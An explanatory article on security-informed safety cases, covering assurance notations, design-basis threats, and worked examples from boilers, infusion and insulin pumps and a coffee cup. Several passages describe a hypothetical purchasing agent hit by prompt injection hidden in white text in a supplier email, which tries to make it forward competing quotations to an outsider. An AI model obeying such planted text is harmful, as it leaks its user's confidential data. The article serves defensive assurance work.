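# Security-informed safety cases, safety–security standards and AI agents that read attacker-controlled content

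## What safety cases assume about accidents, and what attackers change

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil platforms and military systems need one. The practice developed around accidents caused by worn parts, operator errors and design mistakes. Security engineering, which deals with deliberate harm, developed alongside it with its own standards, regulators and vocabulary.

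That separation has become hard to defend. Safety equipment now runs on ordinary computers and communicates over ordinary networks, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) write in *Security-Informed Safety* that the "air gap" supposedly isolating it is often a myth. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, in *Security-informed safety*, calls a safety case that leaves out security "incomplete and unconvincing". A security-informed safety case is one whose claims, arguments and evidence also cover deliberate attack.

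### A small safety case

Suppose a factory runs a steam boiler that may burst if its pressure climbs too high. Over-pressure is the hazard, meaning a system state that can lead to an accident. Risk combines the severity of the accident with its likelihood, so an engineer can reduce risk by moving people away from the boiler or by making over-pressure rarer.

Our engineer picks the second and writes a claim: the boiler exceeds its rated pressure less than once in 100,000 years of operation. The argument is that over-pressure takes three failures in a row. The burner control has to run away, the first automatic cut-out has to miss it, and then the second cut-out has to miss it too. The evidence is a pile of records. Maintenance logs show a runaway burner about once in ten years, and test reports show the first cut-out failing one time in 1,000 and the second one time in 100. The rate of over-pressure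 is then

0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years, ten times better than the claim requires.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. The safety consultancy Adelard developed the simpler one and describes it in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false, evidence is a reference to something like a reliability report, and the argument explains how the evidence supports the claim. Adelard lets authors omit the argument where this step is obvious to the audience.

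Researchers at the University of York developed the other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British non-profit, now maintains it. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) shows a claim as a "goal" in a rectangle, the reasoning as a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and the reference to evidence as a "solution" in a circle.

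GSN also has a symbol for assumptions, and attackers make that symbol important. An assumption in GSN is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and once an author attaches it to a claim, it applies to the whole argument underneath. SCSC's example is that all credible hazards have been identified. The multiplication in the boiler case implicitly assumes that the two cut-outs fail independently of each other. Writing that assumption in an oval marked "A" lets a reviewer see it and object, but doesn't make it true, as SCSC points out about the notation in general.

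An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must build and check a safety function. In an example from the GSN standard, a main protection system gets level 4 and its backup level 2, and a reader could reasonably ask the author to justify the split. Grades are useful for components that failure rates do not suit, such as software. Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Testing therefore rarely gives a credible failure rate for software, so the standards prescribe rigour instead.

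### What changes when someone wants the accident

Attackers don't change the boiler's hazard, but none of the three numbers still holds. Bloomfield and colleagues say that, for safety cases in general, attackers don't change the list of hazards, but engineers have to reassess how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident.

The estimate of how often the burner runs away is the first to stop holding. Someone with access to the burner control can turn it up at any time, without waiting ten years for it to fail. They can also choose the hour, which changes the severity as well as the likelihood. The boiler house may well be empty when a random burst happens, but an attacker can choose a time when people are inside.

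A real design shows the same effect. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher examined the architecture of an experimental self-driving vehicle and considered what would happen if each data flow deviated from the design, including through malicious acts. They concluded that an attacker who sent false data to the component that sets the target speed could trigger the emergency brake, which is meant to prevent accidents, at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a junction. This was an analysis on paper of a research vehicle not built to automotive standards, so it shows a type of failure but does not measure how exposed production cars are.

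The two cut-outs are also vulnerable to an attacker. Safety and security engineers share the principle of layering independent safeguards, which they call "defence in depth", and Bloomfield and colleagues expected security problems to threaten both the strength of the layers and their independence. If both cut-outs take their settings from one maintenance network, an intruder on that network can disable them in the same evening. The second cut-out's one-in-100 failure rate was an average over ordinary days, and its chance of failing is close to one when such an attack has already disabled the first.

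The frequency of successful attacks is the number of attempts per year times the share that succeed, and maintenance logs contain neither figure. Twenty years without a burst boiler is decent evidence that the valves are reliable, but it may mean only that nobody has tried to attack the boiler yet, or that nobody has yet published the password.

Protection also weakens while the plant stays the same. Valves wear on a schedule that an inspector can learn, but a security control can lose most of its value in the week someone works out how to get round it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may shorten the working life that owners can plan for installed equipment. Attackers can also practise. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher observe that once a vehicle is on sale, nothing stops an adversary from buying one, taking it apart and using it as a test bed.

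Safety engineers have long dealt with design faults as well as random failures such as a worn bearing, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that safety standards already required hazard analysis to consider "malevolent and unauthorized actions". A software safety case that rests on rigorous design therefore holds up better against an attacker than one that rests on failure rates. But there is still a gap, because an attacker searches for the input that triggers a bug, while in ordinary use that input comes up only by chance, if at all.

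### Stating whom the system must withstand

Security engineers have no frequency to work from, so they start from people and what they might do. A threat scenario is a way an attacker could cause harm through the system. In one scenario for the boiler, a thief takes a contractor's laptop, joins the maintenance network, switches off both cut-outs and turns up the burner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls these attack scenarios in its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, and says they should cover credible combinations, such as an insider working with an outsider or a cyber-attack that helps an armed intrusion. Each should set out the attacker's path, how long the barriers delay the attacker, and the probability of detection along the way.

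Such scenarios could be extended indefinitely, because one can always imagine a cleverer thief. The nuclear industry limits them with a design-basis threat, which is the attacker, with stated skills and resources, that a system is built to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* gives much the same definition. *Design Basis Threat*, from Australia's nuclear safeguards office (ASNO), compares it to the design-basis accident, the reference accident that engineers design a reactor's safety systems to handle.

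The IAEA guide sets out how a state defines its design-basis threat. Officials first screen the known adversaries for capability, motive and intent, then group the rest into types, adjust the types for policy reasons, tailor them to the site, and settle the text after consulting other authorities. They must ignore existing defences when they judge what an adversary could do, because an operator might later remove a defence that the design-basis threat no longer called for. They should be slow to drop a highly capable adversary merely because it seems to lack a motive. They also may not combine the worst traits of every group into one adversary unless that combination could occur in a real one.

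Cost can also push the assumed capability down. A design-basis threat is thus partly a policy decision, and the IAEA's fact sheet *Design Basis Threat Helps to Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* makes clear that it is not meant to describe the threats that actually prevail.

A design-basis threat lets a safety case replace a claim nobody could check ("attacks succeed less than once in 100,000 years") with one the owner can test by hiring people with the specified skills and letting them try ("an attacker with these skills, this access and this much time does not reach the cut-outs"). Its weakness is that real attackers may exceed it. Bloomfield and colleagues separate resilience to design-basis threats from resilience to threats beyond them, which include known threats dismissed as incredible and threats nobody has thought of. They regard the second as a much harder problem. In the nuclear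 case, the state takes the main responsibility for adversaries beyond the design basis, with the operator assisting. A company that runs a website or a warehouse usually has no such support. The design-basis threat also goes out of date, so the IAEA expects authorities to revisit it when the threat changes or after a security event.

### Three ways of joining the disciplines

Co-assurance means justifying safety and security together, or separately with planned exchanges between the two. Engineers have gone about it in three ways.

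The most ambitious approach is a single merged process, with one model of the system and one argument that covers both accidents and attacks. This exposes conflicts early. For example, a password that keeps intruders off a machine can also keep a tired operator from stopping it, and a merged team has to resolve that conflict during design. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) contains the standard objection that the two professions think differently and safety engineers are not security experts, so a shared model is unlikely to contain a deep security analysis.

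The second way keeps two processes and fixes points at which they exchange results. In the simplest version, the safety team finishes its assessment and ends up "passing the ball", as the 2018 paper puts it, to security engineers, who use the list of dangerous failures as a list of things an attacker might want. The order of the assessments matters. In *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017) searched the literature systematically, found seven integrated methods, and divided them by whether analysts assess safety and security risks in sequence. With a single hand-over, the safety team may never hear about a control that the security team adds, such as a lock or an encryption step that delays a signal. Planned exchanges in both directions address this, but they require more meetings and someone to manage the timetable.

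Security can also be added to an existing safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues do this by going through the claims of a device's existing case one by one and asking what an attacker could do to each. They contrast this with work in avionics that aimed to build an integrated approach from scratch. The vehicle analysis described earlier is a small example, since it added security experts and malicious causes to an established hazard procedure. This is probably the cheapest approach for an owner with a certified product and extensive safety documentation. The risk is that the case will cover only security problems that affect an existing hazard, and so omit a leak of confidential data, which injures nobody, unless someone deliberately adds a claim about it.

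Practice is less settled than this division suggests. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) found little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument and aimed to provide a framework for one. The group behind it was still drafting advice in mid-2025 on how to evaluate risk where safety and security overlap, including how to trade one off against the other, according to the page of SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*.

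### An agent that reads what strangers write

An AI agent is a language model that reads content and takes actions through tools. The purchasing agent, an invented example, works for the buying department of a mid-sized company. It reads suppliers' emails and web pages, searches the company's files, sends email, and places orders up to a set limit. Its user is an employee in the department, the buyer, who tells it what to buy.

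Now suppose a quotation arrives by email, and below the prices, in white type on a white background, the email contains an instruction for whoever processes it to forward the competing quotations to an outside address. If the agent forwards them, the attacker has succeeded with a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an AI agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text.

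This attacker differs from a malicious user, and a safety case has to treat the two separately. A malicious user might be, for example, a buyer who asks the agent to order laptops for his cousin. He has an account, and the company knows his name, can limit what he may request and can discipline him afterwards. The attacker who wrote the quotation has no account and gives the agent no direct orders. She only places content where the agent will read it. In her attack, the buyer is one of the victims, and the agent acts with his permissions, so a check on whether he may read those files passes.

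The agent's safety case has the same problems as the boiler's. Suppose the company runs 10,000 ordinary supplier emails through the agent and finds two wrong orders. This is fairly good evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes on its own, but almost no evidence of how it handles an email written to cause a wrong order. If the company adds a second language model to review each action, the same hidden sentence may mislead both models because both read the email, much as one maintenance network exposed both cut-outs. The order limit is a stronger barrier if the ordering software enforces it regardless of what the model has read, although an attacker who knows the limit can ask for several small orders. She can probably also rent the same model or a similar one and try out wordings until one works. Any design-basis threat for the agent has to include people whose only resource is the ability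 to send it an email.

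## A device safety case rewritten to include attackers

In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues published a worked example of adding security to an existing safety case, and this work later led to codes of practice. Their device could be a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The case is an outline with no test results, but it has enough claims to show where an attacker could affect the argument.

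### Three ways to justify a device

Suppose a hospital is buying infusion pumps and its engineers have to justify the choice. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three ways to do this, drawn as a triangle. The engineers can make claims about the pump's behaviour, for example that it delivers the displayed dose to within a few per cent, and support each claim with evidence. They can show that the pump complies with an accepted standard. They can also search it for vulnerabilities, such as a software routine that crashes when it divides by zero, and show that none causes a problem.

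Most cases need a mixture of the three approaches. If the pump contains a bought-in display module whose maker keeps the design records private, the engineers may be unable to show that the module complies with any standard, so they have to test its behaviour and look for weaknesses instead. Attackers add work at every corner of the triangle, because the case now also needs claims about security properties, compliance with security standards, and a search that includes weaknesses nobody would trigger by accident.

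### The claims before security

The 2013 example concentrates on the device's behaviour and leaves compliance to a fuller case. If "acceptable" means that the device delivers its service, is usable and is safe, the original claims are roughly these:

- The deployed device delivers an acceptable service.
  - It does so now.
    - Users have adequate training.
    - The device, as configured, is acceptable.
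      - The device, as purchased, is acceptable.
        - The example that somebody evaluated is acceptable: it has the right safety properties, its makers have dealt with its vulnerabilities and hazards, and its design keeps down the risks of using it.
        - The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the evaluated one.
  - It will do so in future.
    - It detects events such as component failures and responds to them.

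The argument starts with the pump in use at the bedside and works back to its manufacture. An evaluator examines one pump, but the hospital may then buy four hundred, so the case needs a claim that those four hundred match the one evaluated. The paper calls this claim tricky to support when a digital product has had "small" changes. The case also considers future failures, some of which the pump can handle itself and others it can pass to another system. This version of the case includes only non-malicious events.

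### What attackers change, claim by claim

Safety cases often leave their assumptions about the environment implicit. Bloomfield and colleagues state who the attackers are, what resources they have, and which protections the case relies on others to provide. If the pump's makers assume that the hospital keeps strangers off its network, the hospital should know that they are relying on this.

Beside the original top claim they put a new one, that the deployed service does not facilitate attacks on itself or others. An infected pump might deliver every dose correctly while it attacks the hospital's patient records, and every claim in the original tree could still be true. (The purchasing agent, which can send mail to other companies, would need the same claim.)

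The rewritten case also covers confidentiality. Some information, such as a control algorithm or an industrial recipe, is valuable in itself. Other information helps an attacker prepare, including details of the product, the project's management and the software tools that built it. So the case needs one claim that the system protects valuable information and another that it does not leak anything that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack.

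The claim about the future now has two parts. The device must detect and respond to benign events as before, and also to malicious ones, whose nature and intensity change over its lifetime. The paper calls for this handling to be both preventive and reactive, and suggests adding an explicit claim about resilience because the device will need to adapt and recover.

Some claims keep their wording but need different support. Training has to include security awareness. The claim that the configuration is acceptable may now require a second person to check the settings and tighter control over who can reach the configuration console. The supply-chain claim is also worded the same, but the paper singles it out as particularly significant. The original concern was that a supplier might switch to a newer chip without saying so, but now someone may have swapped the device on purpose.

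Security controls add functions to the evaluated device, and these can conflict with its reliability and availability. In a 2016 article, Bloomfield and colleagues note that many rail and power systems are designed to stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy to put them out of action with a denial-of-service attack. Similarly, a pump that halts whenever it receives a garbled command will not overdose anyone, but an attacker who can send garbled commands can cut off a drug that the patient needs. The 2013 paper predicts trade-offs here and warns that showing security risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a common British test, will be "problematical". This is probably because the test weighs the cost of a measure against the risk it removes, and nobody has a good figure for the risk.

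The most thorough expansion concerns vulnerabilities. The original tree covers weaknesses in the product. The revised tree adds weaknesses by lifecycle stage, from design to disposal, and by organisation. Organisations matter because an attacker can also target the evidence. A software tool might insert hostile code into the pump, or a test laboratory might find a flaw and deliberately leave it out of its report. The paper suggests mapping each claim and item of evidence to the organisation responsible for it, so that a reviewer can see which organisations the case relies on.

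These changes increase the tree from 16 numbered claims to 22, and security has a major effect on several of the original ones. The paper concludes that a large share of such a case has to deal with security directly, and that makers will sometimes have to rework the design, the way they build the device and the justification. This judgment is based on the paper's own diagram of one outline safety case, in which dashed lines mark the new and heavily affected claims. A more detailed case might give a different proportion. The same group repeated the finding in 2016 and 2017, but nobody outside the group seems to have checked the proportion on a finished case.

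### Controls and the eight-step assessment

To support the new claims, Bloomfield and colleagues use Special Publication 800-53 (Revision 4), a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Security controls are measures an organisation can take to reduce security risk. As an illustration, the paper maps controls to two claims. It assigns five to the top claim, including a system security plan and a risk assessment, and ten to the configuration claim, including separation of duties, least privilege (giving each user only the access the job needs) and control of changes to settings.

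The mapping lets the same control support a claim and demonstrate compliance with the catalogue. But a reviewer who knows that the hospital manages its accounts still doesn't know how long those accounts would withstand a skilled intruder. Matching security controls to safety standards is also difficult, according to the paper, because the controls cover products, processes and organisations, while the standards typically follow an engineering lifecycle. The match needs a common classification, which the paper did not have.

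To choose the controls, a team first needs to know the risks. The group's method for this has eight steps, and the team repeats them as it learns more:

1. Describe the system, its services and its assets, and collect existing analyses such as the safety case.
2. Identify who might attack and in what general way.
3. Adjust the models of the system so that they have the right detail for those threats.
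4. Do a preliminary risk analysis of consequences, weaknesses and existing protections, and note the doubts.
5. Work out specific attack scenarios, concentrating on large consequences and on differences from the existing system.
6. Match attackers to scenarios and rank the possible consequences by risk.
7. Review the layers of defence and the uncertainties, ask whether the design-basis threats are appropriate, and pick further controls.
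8. Report to each audience in suitable detail.

The team writes the safety case alongside these steps, so they can still change the design during the assessment if a claim turns out to be weak.

*The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar assessment in Great Britain. ERTMS is the European Railway Traffic Management System, a standardised replacement for national signalling systems. The team first studied the specifications and wrote seven attack scenarios. Attacks launched from a distance generally needed little sophistication and could spread widely, but were relatively easy to mitigate. Attacks that needed local access were harder to scale up and to mitigate.

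For a national version of the system, the team drew two fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. One started from trains moving unsafely and the other from trains not moving when it was safe to proceed. They then graded the capability each attack would need on a scale from A to E. Level A is someone without access who runs programs that others wrote. Level C is someone with a basic grasp of security engineering. Level E is an expert who can build large test beds, time several attacks together and influence expert insiders, which usually means a nation state.

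The severity estimates changed too. The team thought a physical attack might disrupt one part of the network for about a week. A flaw shared by the signalling equipment could disrupt the whole country for several weeks in the worst case, because engineers would have to check every item of the same type.

The result was a set of attacks, each listed with the capability it requires and its worst-case impact. It did not include probabilities, which the team left to government agencies with access to intelligence. The team did not publish its detailed findings because they were proprietary or sensitive.

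### A smart device in a nuclear plant

In 2017 Bloomfield and colleagues applied their approach to smart devices in nuclear plants. These are instruments with a microprocessor whose functions the user cannot reprogram, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. They kept the triangle but set its standards corner aside. They reused the A-to-E levels and expected government agencies to say which level a plant should plan for.

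The 2017 paper mostly describes what would have to change, and it makes the supply-chain claim much more concrete. A plant could buy at random or anonymously, so that suppliers don't know where a device is going. Assessors could examine the devices the plant receives rather than a typical one. The code could carry a digital signature, which would reveal whether it had been replaced anywhere along the way. Assessing every unit costs more, and according to the paper, making this affordable would take new assurance methods and changes to the devices.

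The safety assessment now needs to be confidential too, because knowing how assessors tested a device can help a capable attacker. If the device is bought off the shelf, the plant may also have to restrict access to it through its location and configuration. The safety case should then list these restrictions as conditions of use.

The paper also discusses what happens when safety and security conflict. If the threat is high and the plant is running normally, security can take priority, and the safety analysis has to show that the access restrictions are acceptably safe even though they slow people down. If the plant is in trouble and the threat is low, the plant may relax its security rules, and the security analysis has to show that other measures compensate. When the plant is in trouble and the threat is high, the paper calls the area "very uncertain" and suggests that staff may need a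 manual override. It does not say who should control the override, or how to keep an attacker from faking an emergency to gain access to it.

They conclude that the British assessment process already has the necessary parts, including code analysis and supplier audits, but that assessment, regulation and device design all need significant changes.

### Starting from a coffee cup

In 2023, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada described a narrower method in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*. They propose finishing the safety case first, then searching it for places where a malicious act would invalidate its reasoning. Their 2018 case for over-the-air software updates to cars had treated safety and security as equals. That case helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a security framework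 for such updates. They later came to doubt the equal treatment, because a malicious act can bypass the safeguards that a safety analysis puts in place.

Their example is a fast-food coffee cup, chosen because it contains no software. The main claim in the safety case is that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. An assumption that the cup contains no toxic material lets the analysis focus on burns. The researchers mark that assumption as one that a malicious act may make false. They mark the claims underneath in the same way, including the branch on storage.

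The original storage argument consists of three claims: moisture, pressure and toxic substances cannot harm the stored cups, the packaging carries suitable instructions, and someone checks the storage every week. All of this relies on people doing the right thing. The rewritten case therefore adds three claims: the company vets people with access, it restricts and monitors that access, and the packages are protected from tampering.

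Keeping two separate sets of claims duplicates work and hides interactions, so the researchers reread the wording and noticed that the safety claims were about cups and the security claims were about packages. They reworded the claims so that all six were about packages, then merged them into four. One is that neither accident nor malicious action can harm the cups in a restricted, monitored store. Another is that at least two people check for damage and tampering each week and sign a record that nobody can alter. The researchers describe the two people and the weekly interval as placeholders for a more detailed analysis.

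The method takes little extra work because it reuses an argument that the safety team needed anyway, but it depends on the quality of that argument because it can't mark an assumption that nobody wrote down. Bandur and colleagues say that it is not a full security analysis. It covers only malice that affects safety, so it would miss an infected pump that doses correctly but attacks the patient records. The 2013 tree would cover that pump because it includes a claim about attacks on others. Bandur and colleagues left for future work a comparison with the more common approach of treating safety and security equally.

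### Does the evidence last?

*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) warns that after a system changes, old claims in its safety case may be nonsense or contradict new data, and that the effect of the change may not be obvious. The paper offers a way to automatically highlight some of the parts of a GSN diagram that a change may affect.

That helps when the owner changes the system. But when a stranger publishes a new way to break into an unchanged pump, the person who maintains the case receives no change request. The 2017 nuclear paper gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file so that an engineer can detect tampering. It charts how these functions weakened over time, while a nuclear device may have a design life of decades.

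The paper recommends that security not depend on anything the owner cannot easily change. This is hard for a plant to follow. Staff may struggle to reach the device, an update brings its own safety risks, and redoing the safety justification may take longer than the threat allows. Using several different devices and replacing them in stages may help a little. The 2013 tree includes a claim about future malicious events, so a reviewer can at least ask who is watching for them, but the claim doesn't ensure that anyone is.

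### Can anyone show that the list of attacks is complete?

Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, give "all relevant threats have been identified" as an example of an assumption, the security counterpart of SCSC's example about hazards. (A security assurance case is the same kind of structured argument applied to security alone.)

Bandur and colleagues propose replacing the assumption with a second claim about the effort made to check it. In their example, the main claim is that an expert team found all the hazards with a recognised method. The added claim is that an independent expert team looked for more and found none. They admit this is simple to write but difficult to do well.

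A second team's failure to find anything new seems to be better evidence of completeness for hazards than for attacks. The ways a boiler can burst don't change because someone has looked for them. A second team that finds no new attack shows only that people with its skills couldn't find one in the time they had, and an attacker may have more skill and more time. A more modest claim would be tied to a design-basis threat and worded using the A-to-E levels, for example "a team at level C found no way to change the dose in six weeks." This wording makes it clear that the claim doesn't cover level E.

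### Do these cases make anything safer?

Hardly anyone has measured whether even ordinary safety cases improve safety. In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". All three work at the University of York, where GSN comes from, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The main study they found of how well safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews, and they describe reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Some critics would rather spend the effort on detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry.

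Habli and colleagues point out that almost every safety activity is hard to evaluate, and they don't conclude that safety cases fail. They say the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. Answering it would take control studies, shared data and published examples, all of which are scarce. Security probably makes it harder to answer. The railway team could not publish its detailed results, and the nuclear paper treats the assessment itself as information worth protecting. There are also few attacks to count. In 2016, Bloomfield and colleagues counted the December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off 80,000 customers, as only the third public example of a targeted intrusion that caused outages or physical damage.

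Research on security cases has not filled the gap. Mohamad and colleagues narrowed 8,440 search results to 51 papers. They found methods for building the cases, but validation and tool support were lacking, and only 12 of the papers had an author from industry. Six papers justified security cases on the grounds that the approach was already proven in safety, which is a weak reason given what the York researchers found. The most common reason, in eight papers, was compliance with standards and regulation.

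Another danger is that people who argue that their system is safe will look for evidence that agrees with them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with cases written after the fact and cases treated as paperwork. He expects a better process to help more than new notations would, and wants safety case writers to look for ways in which the system may not be safe. Asking what an attacker would do to each claim in a case is one way to do that, and this is probably the best argument for the method, but it doesn't remove the bias. Bloomfield and colleagues (2016) discuss a 2013 presentation whose speaker used a flight simulator to claim that he could hijack an aircraft with an Android phone. They say that a proper security-informed case would show the simulation to be unrealistic. They may well be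 right, but their article doesn't include such a case.

Carmakers cannot wait for the research to settle this, because the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 already requires cybersecurity arguments (*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025).

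## Keeping safety and security arguments separate but coordinated: an insulin pump

The 2013 device case and the coffee-cup case both added attackers to an existing safety argument. Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly of the University of York proposed instead that the safety and security teams each keep their own argument and agree in advance when to compare them. They call this independent co-assurance, and their method for it is the Safety-Security Assurance Framework.

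### Why not merge everything?

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, reviewed existing merged methods and argued that none had spread widely because they left out too much of how real projects run. SAHARA, for example, is a structured brainstorming session about hazards and attacks that takes a lot of time and assumes every participant is competent. Security teams are often small and short of qualified people, so they may not be able to attend as many meetings as the safety team.

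Safety and security also work at different speeds, and several major security patches can come out in less time than it takes to repeat a merged analysis. The two fields measure risk differently too, so Johnson and Kelly reject a single combined score, which would discard information about how uncertain each estimate is. Safety certification also needs a transparent argument, but that transparency gives attackers what Johnson and Kelly call a "clear blueprint".

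They think complete separation is no better, because the teams then discover conflicts late, when changes cost more. BSI, the British standards body, also reports in a white paper that experts in both fields want ways to take account of each other without changing how they work.

Low adoption is weak evidence against merging the safety and security arguments. Engineers in regulated industries may be slow to adopt any new method, and the York framework was only a proposal in 2019. The staffing and timing problems are better arguments against merging, and they probably apply to most large projects.

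Johnson and Kelly reworded a set of software safety principles for security to give the safety and security arguments a common structure. Under the reworded principles, engineers define security requirements, preserve their intent while breaking them into more detailed requirements, show that the software meets them, and deal with any vulnerabilities that the software's behaviour introduces. The confidence they need in this work depends on how much the software contributes to the risk.

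### The two models

Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety and Security* (2020), develops the framework in detail. The framework's two parts are a technical risk model, which covers what can go wrong in the system, and a socio-technical model, which covers the people and organisations behind the arguments.

The technical model concentrates on interaction risks, whose chain of causes crosses between safety and security. For example, a firewall might block a message telling a machine to stop. A security engineer might think the firewall was working correctly, while a safety engineer who didn't know about it would never have considered the failure.

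The teams manage these risks in five steps:

1. Together, they agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms, and the points at which they will exchange information.
2. Each team plans its own analysis and records any information it is missing.
3. Each team writes its own argument and connects it to the evidence.
4. The teams link their results, for example by drawing a causal connection from a threat to a hazard.
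5. They update the links and arguments when something changes.

The links then serve as evidence in a third argument that the teams are managing each interaction risk acceptably. Johnson doesn't fix the number of exchange points, because it depends on regulation, resources and what each analysis needs from the other. Security work can start months after safety work, as long as the teams have agreed on what they will exchange.

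The socio-technical model covers the reasons to trust that third argument. Suppose the argument is that an attack cannot stop a safety message from arriving, and the evidence is an analysis of possible scenarios. The analysis is good evidence only if the analysts knew their subject and covered enough scenarios. Johnson collected more than 100 such supporting claims and grouped the factors behind them into concepts, structure, people, process and technology. Some factors, such as the analysts' competence, affect the argument directly. Others, such as cost and company culture, affect it indirectly. For example, a firm whose hiring policy rules out a security expert can't claim that an expert checked the links.

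Directors first set policy, and project managers arrange people and money. Teams then work through these questions alongside the five steps. One question is who is responsible for the risks that fall between safety and security. Johnson compares this role to that of the engineer responsible for the interfaces between a system's components.

### The pump, exchange by exchange

An insulin pump contains a small computer that takes information from the patient, such as the latest meal, and runs a motor that delivers insulin. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. Johnson built the example largely from other researchers' published analyses to imitate two teams working separately. It therefore shows how the exchanges work on paper, but not how real teams would behave.

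At the first exchange, the teams give each other their definitions. They can share one definition of risk, because the medical-device safety standard ISO 14971 and the security guidance AAMI TIR57 use the same one. They keep separate definitions of likelihood, which the safety engineers may take from service records but the security engineers have to estimate. Unless the dictionary records this difference, a "low" likelihood from one team could mislead the other.

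They also settle the later exchange points. AAMI TIR57 has three, which Johnson treats as the minimum for certification. She suggests adding more for security controls that contribute to hazards and for safety requirements that create vulnerabilities.

The teams then work separately. The safety team writes an argument with a claim for each hazard. One claim is that the pump's designers have adequately dealt with excess insulin caused by a command. The evidence for this claim is a fault tree, which includes a malicious command as one cause. The safety team needs the security team to assess that cause.

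The security team has to decide which parts of the system are most worth protecting. The safety team's severity ratings can help because they show how badly a failure would harm the patient. In a railway example elsewhere in the thesis, the safety team likewise tells the security team which assets are valuable and what would happen if they were lost.

At the linking exchange, the security team brings an attack-defence tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker might reach a goal and the measures that block them. One measure restricts physical access to the pump's wired connection. Experts from both teams recognise that the malicious command in the attack tree is the same event as the one in the fault tree, and they link the two trees there. The safety team can then use the result without learning the details of the attack. If someone finds a way round the restriction on the wired connection,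 the malicious command becomes possible, excess insulin can follow, and the safety claim loses its support.

The last exchange uses three real vulnerabilities in the Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump, which researchers disclosed in October 2016. Johnson (2021) lists them in *Rise of the Robots* as unencrypted communications, weak pairing between the pump and its remote control, and no protection against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again. In the example, the security team adds them to the wireless branch of the attack tree, and the link flags the claim about excess insulin. The link doesn't show how to repair the argument, so the safety team and the manufacturer decide what to do, which might mean recalling the pump.

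The wireless branch was already in the tree, so these flaws had an obvious place to go. Johnson acknowledges that the method cannot represent a risk nobody has thought of, although the teams can add it once they know about it. (For the purchasing agent, a newly published prompt injection would play the same part. The security team would add it, and the link would show which claim about orders needs another look.)

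In a second exercise, Johnson took a hazard list and a threat list for hospital infusion pumps from two publications. She labelled each entry with one or more of eight headings, such as timing, trust and recovery, and linked entries that shared a heading. A single threat could be linked to five hazards, so she recommends starting with the links whose source is most severe.

The exercise revealed three interaction risks that the published threat guidance did not list. In one, malware stops staff from retrieving patient records. Hospitals often cannot treat a patient without a history, so a hazard that the safety list rated "moderate" might need to become "major". In another, the engineers might not have built the battery system to the highest integrity level because the safety list also rated a low battery as moderate. An attacker could exploit that across many connected pumps. The security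 team can therefore use safety ratings to identify where a product is likely to be weaker.

### When the two teams want different things

Johnson's eight headings come with typical conflicts and questions for the teams to ask. Four of them are:

| Heading | Typical conflict | Question for the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Failure behaviour | Locking a system down after a fault makes a safety function unavailable | What do "fail safe" and "fail secure" each mean for this system? |
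| Recovery | A security incident prevents a safety function from restarting | What has priority during recovery? |
| Resources | A safety function doesn't get priority on a shared processor | How does the system divide shared resources? |
| Detection | Logs kept for safety reveal information useful to an attacker | Does the system use error codes and logs? |

None of the headings has a rule for whether safety or security takes priority, so experts from both teams have to negotiate. Johnson wants the reasons for their decision recorded as carefully as the decision itself. She repeats a story from the software architect Rick Kazman about a programmer who traced a nasty bug to code he had written eight years earlier and forgotten.

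Emergency access is a good test of this coordination. Suppose the insulin pump accepts commands only from someone who enters a code, and a paramedic finds the patient unconscious with low blood sugar. The safety team wants anyone to be able to stop the pump, while the security team wants nobody to control it without permission. Johnson's questions include what a security control is meant to achieve and which serious safety risks it affects. The code is meant to keep strangers from giving insulin, so the teams could agree that a button on the pump stops delivery without a code, while increasing the dose or sending any wireless command still requires one. A long interruption in delivery is also dangerous, so the safety team might add an alarm. The security team would accept the risk that anyone who can touch the pump can stop it.

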